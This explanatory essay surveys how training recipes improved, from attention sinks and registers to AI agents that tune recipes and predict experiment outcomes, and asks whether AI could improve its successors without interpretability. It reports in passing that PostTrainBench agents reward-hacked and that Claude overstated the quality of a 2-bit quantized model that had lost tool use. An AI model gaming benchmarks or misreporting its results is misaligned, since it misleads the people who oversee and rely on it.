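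The team found that most heads put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, which it called attention sinks. Softmax makes the shares add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are available to every later one.

Keeping the first four tokens doesn't change training, but Xiao's team also tested a method that does. They trained models with 160 million parameters, one of them with an extra learned token at the start of every text. With one initial token kept, that model's perplexity was 18.01, compared with 18.49 for the ordinary model. With four kept, the figures were 18.02 and 18.05. The extra token meant that only one initial token had to be kept in long conversations, but it barely improved prediction otherwise.

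Another remedy, which a programmer named Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

If an attention head has three tokens with logits of −5, ordinary softmax gives each token a third of the attention. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator cuts their combined share to 2%, so the head can give almost no attention to any token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in 2025, replace the 1 with a learned number for each head. This is probably the clearest sign that research on attention sinks has influenced a major company's recipe, but OpenAI did not publish an ablation showing how much it helps.

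*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar result mainly by trial and error. It compared several places to put a gate, a learned multiplier that depends on the input. Gating the output of attention worked best, and it improved models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The paper attributes the gain to the extra non-linearity and to gates that are mostly close to zero. The attention sinks also disappeared.

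*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks appear even in small language models, but not in models of up to a billion parameters that replace softmax with a function whose attention shares need not add up to 1. This supports the explanation Xiao's team gave, but does not establish that removing sinks makes a model perform better.

### Registers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that some patches in plain background areas had activations with an unusually large norm. They concluded that the network was using these uninformative patches as storage for other calculations, which made its representation of those parts of the image worse. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, for the network to use instead. The large norms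 disappeared from the patches, and they reported the best results yet for self-supervised models (trained without labels) on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image.

The first clue was a norm, which is a training statistic, but the remedy depended on a hypothesis about what the network used the tokens for. Adding blank tokens is simple, so someone might have tried it without that hypothesis. But a developer who tested only whole-image classification could have missed the benefit, because the main reported gains were on other tasks. Meta, where Darcet worked, kept these blank tokens, called registers, in its later DINOv3 models.

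Researchers are still examining how general the problem is. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several kinds of model and, in each, counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so finding them doesn't show a problem unless they also behave differently from other tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the large norms and moves their effect to an added token without retraining. This method takes more detailed insight than Darcet's team needed, but it repairs a finished model instead of improving how the next one is trained.

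### Has interpretability research sped up AI progress?

Some people worried about the dangers of advanced AI fear that interpretability research could make it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways this could happen: a finding could directly improve a model, inspire someone else's improvement, or help developers test ideas faster. They knew of two papers on improving models whose authors confirmed that research on induction heads was a core motivation. Otherwise, they thought research into particular trained networks had led to very few gains that would not have happened without it.

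That record may reflect the current state of interpretability more than its potential. In comments that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, Lucius Bushnaq attributes the lack of gains to "current interpretability being really bad". He expects understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand would carry a high risk of massive improvements, because developers found current architectures mostly by guesswork. Neel Nanda also thinks the field has had little effect on capabilities mainly because it is not yet very good. Stephen Casper adds that methods for making networks easier to interpret often make them perform worse. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that researchers may sometimes have good reason to keep their findings private.

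Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a broad review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). The review says that developers have not needed to understand networks' inner workings to make them more capable, and that they still train models mostly without this understanding. It mentions H3 as an example of how interpretability might help. Interpretability researchers have an interest in showing that their work is useful, which makes the admission more credible, though those who worry about capabilities also have a reason to play down their influence on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise writes that AI as a whole is further ahead than efforts to interpret it.

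There appears to be no documented case from 2026 of an interpretability finding changing the training recipe of a frontier model. Companies still invest in the research. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba released tools that break the activations of the company's Qwen3 models into features people can interpret. They demonstrated the tools by making finished models refuse requests rather than by training better ones.

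The published record could be misleading, because companies choose what to publish. An engineer might trace a failure to a particular group of attention heads, correct the training data and never write about it. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge this selective publication. But companies also keep quiet about gains they find by trial and error, so secrecy alone does not imply that insight accounts for a larger share of gains than the published record suggests. Interpretability may also have shaped how engineers think about networks in general, and nobody has found a way to measure that.

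### Where these gains came from

The change to AlexNet's filters came from mechanistic insight, and trial and error confirmed it. Registers and the extra sink token came from both mechanistic insight and training statistics. For H3, the choice of tasks came from mechanistic insight, the multiplications came from earlier theory, and test scores led to its acceptance. Gated attention came from trial and error. The sentiment neuron led to no documented change.

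Mechanistic insight has therefore produced only a few gains, which have probably mattered more for vision than for language. In language models, the measured effects range from almost nothing for the sink token to a near-tie with the transformer for H3. None has a measured compute-equivalent gain at the scale of a commercial model, and removing all of them would probably make today's language models only slightly worse.

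## What have AI agents achieved by improving training recipes themselves?

AI agents, which are language models that read files, write code and run programs, have already improved several small training recipes, mostly by tuning settings and applying techniques people had already published. People found most improvements to training recipes with little more than code, chips and a score, and developers can give agents all three.

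The agents work in a loop. An agent reads the current training program, proposes a change, edits the code and starts a short training run. If the score improves, the edited program becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent discards the edit and tries something else.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy released a small version of this loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent may edit only one file, which holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop. A second file prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not touch it. In a third file, a person gives the agent instructions in plain English. As Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* explains, every run lasts exactly five minutes, so a change that slows down each step has to make up for the lost time. The score is the validation loss in bits per byte:

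bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A loss of 3.28 nats per token, with tokens averaging 4.5 bytes, equals 1.05 bits per byte. Unlike loss per token, bits per byte can fairly compare models with different vocabulary sizes.

Karpathy let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his program for training a model as good as GPT-2. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The agent tested these changes on a 12-layer model, according to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, and Karpathy then applied them all to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (*Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch*, The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026).

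One of the 20 changes added a missing scale factor to attention. nanochat normalizes its queries and keys, which limits the size of the logits and therefore how strongly a head can favor one key over another. If two keys have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. Multiplying both logits by 1.5 raises its share to 95%. Another change added regularization to a set of embeddings that Karpathy had left unregularized. Both changes fixed oversights in a program that an expert had tuned by hand.

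A few days before the agent's 11% improvement, Karpathy and a contributor had cut the time on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, by switching to a different training dataset. That single change saved more than the agent's 20 changes together. The agent could not have found it in the released version of autoresearch, because the choice of data is in the file it may not edit. The leaderboard time had fallen to 1.65 hours by 14 March, with two entries labelled autoresearch, according to RepoPilot, a site that generates summaries of code repositories.

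Critics quoted by Kahn said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, which companies had used for years to search automatically for better models and settings. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its previous experiments and use the internet. But he conceded that without more specific instructions, the agent tends to do something like ordinary tuning of settings. Both sides have a point, since the method allowed the agent to do much more than it did. Kahn adds that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself.

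A loop like this also depends on how much its score measures. *3 posts tagged “autoresearch”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the programmer Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to make a 397-billion-parameter model run on a laptop. Claude reported that storing most of the weights in 2 bits gave output indistinguishable from the 4-bit version's. Woods later found that the 2-bit version could no longer use tools properly, so he went back to 4 bits, which reduced the speed from at least 5.5 tokens per second to 4.36.

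### A published log of 1,197 trials

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on three tasks and recorded every trial, including the failures. Five or ten Claude Opus 4.7 agents worked in parallel on each task, each responsible for one part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the architecture. Before proposing a change, an agent read a summary of all the agents' earlier trials. Once a run had started, no human chose proposals or repaired failed trials.

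| Task | Goal | Trials | Kept | Score before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Lowest bits per byte with code and weights that fit in 16 megabytes, after 10 minutes of training | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 → 1.0722 | −0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12 | Highest average benchmark score for a 12-layer nanochat model, within 90 minutes | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 → 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Shortest training time that reaches 96% accuracy on small photographs | 97 | 4 | 26.36 s → 25.15 s | −4.59% |

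Altogether, the agents kept 45 of 1,197 changes, or 3.8%, compared with about 2.9% for autoresearch.

Earlier entrants in Parameter Golf, a public contest, had already lowered the score from 1.2244 to 1.0810. The agents' 900 trials added about 6% to that gain, though the last improvements are usually the hardest. One agent applied the z-loss, the penalty that PaLM's developers had used to stop logits from drifting. It applied the penalty only during the test, where the rules let a model keep learning from text it has already been scored on. The score improved, but the submission was 2,056 bytes too large. Nine trials later, an agent kept the penalty and saved the space elsewhere.

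Most of the 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 came from using more compute within the 90-minute limit, rather than getting more out of the same compute. An agent first noticed that some attention layers used a slow kernel on the team's machines and switched them all to a fast one, which raised the score to 0.1695. Agents then used the spare time to train on more text, raising the target from 12 training tokens per parameter to 100 and later 130. This took the score to 0.2241 and accounts for 87% of the total gain. According to Karpathy's instructions for nanochat, a 12-layer run takes about five minutes on eight of the same chips, so the original recipe probably left much of the 90 minutes unused, even with the slow kernel.

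On the photographs, 81 of the 97 trials missed the accuracy requirement. The agents saved time by skipping most of the accuracy checks during training, cutting the run from 45 passes over the data to 42, and raising the learning rate. One fast version reached only 95.956%. An agent then halved that version's warmup, which raised the average over ten runs to 96.008%. That clears the requirement by less than one test image per run, so it could be luck.

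Ning and colleagues also tested how much the record of earlier trials helped. They repeated the first 200 Parameter Golf trials with agents that could see the best program and its score but not what others had tried:

| Agents | Improvements in 200 trials | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the record | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Ten identical agents with the record | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One agent with the record | 14 | 1.0754 |
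| Ten specialists without the record | 3 | 1.0774 |

Without the record, the agents found their last improvement at trial 75. Their changes exceeded the time limit for the test in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for specialists who had the record. The starting program already used nearly all the allowed time, and agents without the record had to rediscover this in each new session. The team ran each version only once, so the small differences between the first three rows may be chance, but the gap between 16 improvements and 3 is less likely to be.

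The agents worked on architecture as well as numerical settings. By a strict count, 157 of the 1,197 trials came from architecture specialists or changed the architecture. But Ning and colleagues write that the agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer had been. The agents could search the web, and on Parameter Golf they also had a library of earlier contest entries. These sources helped them find good ideas but make it hard to tell how many they would have had on their own.

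The three searches used at most about 4,800 GPU hours. At the $3 an hour Karpathy gives for such chips, that would cost around $14,000, not counting the cost of running Claude.

### From reproducing records to setting them

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small GPT-2 to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips. Muon first proved itself there. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. An agent gets the program behind one record and has to make it as fast as the next one. In some versions it also gets a description of the change that people made, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. If the old record is t₁, the next one is t₂ and the agent reaches t, its score is

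(t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂)

If people cut training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9.5, the agent has recovered a quarter of the speed-up. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled, even when given detailed descriptions of what to do.

Those models are now several generations old, and agents have since helped set new records in the same race. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). Four of the later records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One agent combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and another improved how a kernel reads memory. A third changed distributed training and the gating of shortcuts between layers. The fourth raised the lowest learning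 rate in the schedule and began training on shorter texts. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate and found that each imported or adapted an existing idea. It rated many recent human records the same way, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. How much people guided the agents and how many attempts failed are also unknown. Depth may matter less than it seems, because in METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times faster, while all the deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speed-up of 31-fold.

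### Agents that post-train models

PostTrainBench tests the later stage of training. An agent gets a small base model, one benchmark to improve and ten hours on a single GPU. It has to find or write its own training data, choose a method and hand in a trained model. The full test combines four base models with seven benchmarks on mathematics, science, programming, tool use, health and writing. The overall score gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

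1 / (score of the official model − score of the base model)

where the official model is the version that the base model's own developer post-trained. A benchmark on which post-training usually brings little therefore counts for more. Graduate-level science questions, for example, have three times the weight of tool use.

Agents have improved quickly on this test. The newest results are in *TrainExplorer* (2026), which also introduces an agent system of that name:

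| Model or agent | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Official models | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two thirds of the performance gap between the base models and the official ones, while GPT-5.4 closed about a quarter. On tool use, the models GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94.4%, higher than the official models' 85.0%, partly because an agent can train for one benchmark at a time, whereas an official model has to be good at many tasks. Ning and colleagues note that PostTrainBench also exposed cases of reward hacking, in which agents cheated.

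Several groups have tried to improve agents' results by giving them better procedures. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 fixed routines for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records, and its score rose from 23.2 to 26.9. But the same model without these routines scored only 19.0 in TrainExplorer's table, 4.2 points lower than in Yu's test, so differences between test runs can evidently be as large as the gain from the routines. TrainExplorer, which draws on a library of over 300 papers and changes only one part of the recipe at a time, had a larger advantage, beating Claude Code by 7.3 points when both used the same language model.

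In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several training recipes, and a statistical method predicts from earlier results which one is most worth trying. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 41.1 across mathematics, coding and science, compared with 15.4 for the best rival system.

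### Kernels and the companies' own figures

Outsiders can in principle check these experiments, but the largest claims come from AI companies and concern their private systems. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which has language models rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, much like the search that produced Lion. The company reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If both figures are right, that kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Ning and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve works on algorithms and infrastructure rather than whole training recipes.

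Anthropic tests whether Claude can speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic reports that the speed-up grew from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A speed-up that large is possible only if the original code is slow, so it isn't comparable to the 11% that autoresearch gained on a program Karpathy had already tuned.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic still reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Agents may speed up coding without shortening the training runs a company has to wait for.

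OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim, too, rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

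### What the agents knew about the networks they trained

For the systems with published methods, it is possible to list the evidence that guided the search:

| System | Evidence |
|---|---|
| autoresearch | Code, validation loss, earlier experiments, the internet |
| Agents of Ning and colleagues | Code, scores, running times, file sizes, error messages, earlier trials, the internet |
| Agents tested by Zhao and colleagues | Code, training time and loss, program output, sometimes a description of the known improvement |
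| AutoTrainess | Benchmark scores, 15 sample answers from each test, records of earlier runs |
| TrainExplorer | Benchmark scores, changes in individual answers, published papers |
| System of Liu, Tang and colleagues | Sample training data, earlier recipes and their scores in each subject |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel search | Code, correctness tests, running times |

None of this evidence concerns what particular weights compute. The sample answers come closest, but like R1-Zero's reasoning, they are only text that a model has written. Ning's agents had tools that could check a program's syntax, count its parameters and compare two versions of it, but none that analysed a trained network. One change in the final Parameter Golf recipe altered how the program compresses the finished weights, a step that uses statistics about the network's activations, but the program calculates these statistics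 automatically, and the agents judged the change by the final score.

The agents could still have drawn indirectly on insight into trained networks, through the papers they had read. For example, the final Parameter Golf recipe has a gate on the output of each attention head, and such gates appear in research on attention sinks. But gated attention was developed mainly through trial and error.

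## How much does choosing the right experiments matter?

In the runs with published counts, agents that tune training recipes kept only 3 to 4% of the changes they tried, so someone who could tell in advance which changes would work could skip most of the tests. Researchers call this ability research taste. Testing every possible recipe would make taste unnecessary, but there are far too many. Twenty changes that can each be on or off give about a million combinations, and testing them all in five-minute runs would take one machine about ten years.

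### What a better hit rate saves

The hit rate is the share of tested changes that turn out to be improvements. At a hit rate of 3%, finding 20 improvements takes about 20 / 0.03 ≈ 670 trials. Whether that is a lot depends on how much compute each trial takes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, put the compute for training even a small model, with 486 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens at about 45 GPU-hours.

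| Hit rate | Trials for 20 improvements | With five-minute runs | With runs of 45 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 670 | 56 hours | 30,000 GPU-hours |
| 6% | 330 | 28 hours | 15,000 GPU-hours |

Doubling the hit rate halves the compute needed in both cases. With five-minute runs, that saves a little over a day, so an agent can get by with poor guesses. With the longer runs, it saves 15,000 GPU-hours, or over $200,000 at the price Lin's team assumes.

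Taste also reduces the number of false improvements. Suppose a useless change passes the test by luck one time in 40. If 3% of proposals help, finding 20 real improvements takes about 670 trials, which also let through about 16 false ones. If 6% help, it takes about 330 trials, and the number of false ones falls to about 8.

This arithmetic treats all improvements as equally large and the hit rate as constant. In practice, a recipe gets harder to improve as the easy changes run out, and one good idea can improve it more than 20 small ones.

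### Random search as a baseline

Researchers have overestimated the value of careful choice before. Developers used to tune settings by testing every combination of a few values, called a grid. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that testing random combinations usually works better, because only a few settings matter much and developers don't know in advance which ones. With two settings, nine grid trials test only three values of each, while nine random trials test nine. Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with experts' mix of grid search and manual tuning on networks with 32 settings. Random search did as well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

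Neural architecture search uses a program to look for good network designs. One well-known method, ENAS, trains a second network to propose them. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) also found that random search did at least as well as ENAS on two standard benchmarks when it stopped weak candidates early.

In both studies, people had already used much of their judgment to choose the settings, ranges and building blocks, so a random pick usually gave a working network. Random choice does badly when the options haven't been narrowed this way, as the search that produced Lion showed. Anyone who claims that clever selection helps should still compare it with random picks from the same options.

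In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared informed choices of experiments with random ones. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research setups and had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly choose 3 of 16 proposed changes. In one setup, which used a small language model, informed choice clearly beat chance. The best of three random picks fell short of the best available change by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte. Claude's picks fell short by 0.0028 when it saw only descriptions of the changes, and by 0.0007 when it also saw 320 earlier results.

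### Training a model to propose changes

Lin's team, which shares several members with Wang's, tried to train this kind of judgement into a model. The obvious method is reinforcement learning that rewards each proposal by the gain it brings in a real training run. By the team's estimate, this would take 25,600 runs, 1.15 million GPU-hours and over $16 million. Their method, LM2LM, replaces most of the runs with predictions:

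1. The proposer, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, reads a recipe and some earlier results and writes eight proposals.
2. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model with real experimental results in its prompt, predicts how much each proposal would lower the loss.
3. Reinforcement learning makes proposals with high predicted gains more likely.
4. Three times during training, the team runs 30 to 40 of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt.

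This took 200 real runs, including 100 before training began. The team then tested each proposer with real runs on tasks it had set aside, some with ordinary language models and some with diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models:

| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary models | Harmful proposals | Average gain, diffusion models | Harmful proposals |
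|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3.8-27B) | −7.9 | 70.4% | −4.2 | 59.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 2.0 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Trained proposer | 17.1 | 39.2% | 7.1 | 7.6% |

With past results in its prompt, GPT-6 Sol made fewer harmful proposals than the trained proposer, but its average gain was smaller. A developer who can discard failed proposals would usually prefer the trained proposer's larger average gain. When the team fine-tuned the base model to imitate past proposals that had lowered the loss, its average on ordinary models fell to −23.0.

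These shares can't be compared with the agents' 3% hit rate. Lin's team measured every proposal against the same starting recipe, while an agent's change has to improve a recipe that already includes all the agent's earlier successes. Most of the trained proposer's advantage on ordinary models also came from one family, Qwen3. Without Qwen3, the proposer's average gain was 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best rival. On nanochat its average was −1.9, and no proposer found a gain much larger than the random variation between runs, probably because Karpathy had already tuned the program carefully.

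The corrections in step 4 kept the predictions useful. In a longer run without them, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at telling which of two proposals was better fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to suggest changes that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrongly expected a gain from changing how many tokens nanochat processes per optimizer step, and that change grew from about 30% of the nanochat proposals to 79%. In the run with corrections, the team tested the change seven times, and it did harm in five. GPT-6 Sol then predicted that the change would do harm, and its share of the proposals fell to 8%.

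The corrections affected the final gains less than this collapse might suggest. A proposer trained with 200 real results from the start and no corrections still averaged 14.8 on ordinary models, compared with 17.1 when corrections were used.

### How well can experts and models predict results?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed experts pairs of ideas from language-processing papers and asked which had worked better. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time. The size of the lead is uncertain because the sample is small (29 correct answers against 22), and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the fine-tuned model reached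 77%, while standard models of the time, including o3, were close to chance.

Newer models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict the effects of 269 changes to programs for data-science contests. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change greatly improved the score, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 60% of the true improvement. The 82% may overstate the models' ability, because the team had requested that half of the changes be designed to make the score worse, and those may be easier to recognize than failed attempts to improve it.

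Single predictions are only part of taste, since a researcher also learns from each result and decides what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this over whole projects. In each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert planned the experiments and the same coding agent carried them out, so programming skill counted for little. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The result is a compute multiplier:

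multiplier = (compute the expert needs for a score) / (compute the model needs for the same score)

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt at each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

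The experts still handled random variation better. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. It found no component that was missing from the literature, either in those submissions or in the experts'.

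### Research without a fixed score

TasteVal gives researchers a score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had come close to the experts on TasteVal with a multiplier of 0.84. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU time.

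The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU setups. But the researchers behind the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the researchers later gave too, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

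Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Neither question was about improving a training recipe, but the agents' main mistake could easily occur in that kind of research too, because a failed test may mean that the idea is bad or only that the test was too small.

### Why small tests can mislead

When the gain from a change depends on scale, a small test can favour the wrong change. Suppose change A saves 10% of the compute at every scale, while change B is 5% less efficient in a small test but becomes 20% more efficient with every tenfold increase in compute. An agent that relies on the small test keeps A and discards B, even though after four such increases B would have a compute-equivalent gain of 0.95 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 2, compared with 1.1 for A.

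Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives multi-query attention as an example of a change that helps mainly at larger scale. It saves memory by letting attention heads share keys and values. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. Developers later used it in larger models such as PaLM. Josephson estimates that changes of this kind account for perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains, with most of that coming from the transformer. His experiments used only models with 165 million parameters, so they can't show how a gain changes with scale, and his estimate depends on the same uncertain extrapolations as other figures for the transformer.

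Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might accelerate its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is probably enough to spot a promising change if researchers use taste and theory to guide the search. If Josephson is right, taste matters most in deciding which disappointing small results deserve a bigger test. The evidence on AI systems does not yet cover that decision, because TasteVal's tasks each use a single chip and the largest model in Lin's final tests had 486 million parameters.

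### Is taste understanding or memory?

Taste in experiments could be an understanding of how networks behave that a researcher can't fully put into words. It could also be a good memory for what has worked before.

Several findings suggest that memory of past results matters more than reasoning or intuition. Wang's team tested 13 language models as predictors in one setup, and the weakest model with past results ranked changes better than the strongest without them. Giving Claude Opus 5 more time to reason raised the correlation between its ranking and the true one only from 0.61 to 0.65, while past results raised it to 0.89 even with little reasoning. In Wen's study, training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone worked, but training it on written reasoning about the same pairs left it no better than chance. The experts in that study individually agreed with the majority view 75% of the time, but that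 view was right only half the time, so any intuition about networks they shared did not help them on those pairs.

Wang's team also tried a simple method that predicts a change's effect by averaging the results of the most similar past changes. Within one setup, it often beat a language model that had no past results, but it did poorly when it had to use results from other setups. Its average correlation with the true ranking was then 0.36, compared with 0.63 for Claude without any results and 0.73 for Claude with the same ones. In one case, the method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without any past results, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

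Claude may have worked this out from the recipe, or it may have read about similar experiments, since nanochat is a popular public program. LM2LM is better evidence of transfer. When Lin's team removed every Qwen3 result from training, the proposer still achieved an average gain of 53.7 on Qwen3 models. GPT-6 Sol, given past results from other model families, achieved an average gain of 21.6.

So these models do more than look up old results. They seem to grasp how the parts of a recipe fit together, which they can learn from code and papers. The predictors in these studies saw descriptions, settings and scores, but never a trained network's weights. Like the agents, they may still have drawn on insight from papers they had read. Training a model without interpretability papers and checking whether its predictions get worse could test this, but none of these studies tried it.

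## Does the record show that AI could improve its successors without understanding them?

Suppose an automated researcher, an AI agent that improves training recipes by experiment, knows nothing about what the weights of any network compute, including its own. The history of deep learning suggests that this would not stop it from building a better successor:

1. People found nearly all documented capability gains without mechanistic insight.
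2. An automated researcher can do what those people did.
3. The methods that produced past gains will also produce future ones.
4. So a lack of mechanistic insight would not stop an automated researcher from improving its successors.

The first premise has the most evidence. Exceptions such as registers and AlexNet's filters are few, and developers could probably have found most of them by trying alternatives. Companies' unpublished work would have to differ greatly from the published record to overturn the premise.

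AI agents have tuned settings, written faster kernels and post-trained small models, but they have done nothing comparable to deriving μP or inventing the transformer. The people who developed μP and the transformer did not rely on knowing what trained weights compute, so an agent that can't match them must be missing something else, such as judgement or originality.

The third premise is about the future, so no record can establish it. The most serious objections are to either this premise or the second.

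Even if all three premises are true, progress could still be slow or limited by other factors. It could also be fast without being self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction, defining self-amplifying progress as progress in which the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next.

### Will the easy finds run out?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert revived Allen and Greaves's complexity brake in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He applies it to the growing difficulty of building a leading model rather than to the difficulty of understanding a brain. He expects AI to become central to the work, but thinks the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments will still determine its pace. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

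One of his reasons is that each additional agent adds less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to have the same ideas, and few people could think up 300 tasks a day for them. Company leaders will also still decide which projects get the chips.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only a share λ of the apples, while people can reach them all. If a company spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share left on the tree is

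λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

With λ = 0.6 and no human work, 40% of the apples remain however much the company spends on agents. A more capable model raises λ, so each new generation can pick some more apples before it stalls. Agents can keep this going without people only if enough improvements lie just above their current reach.

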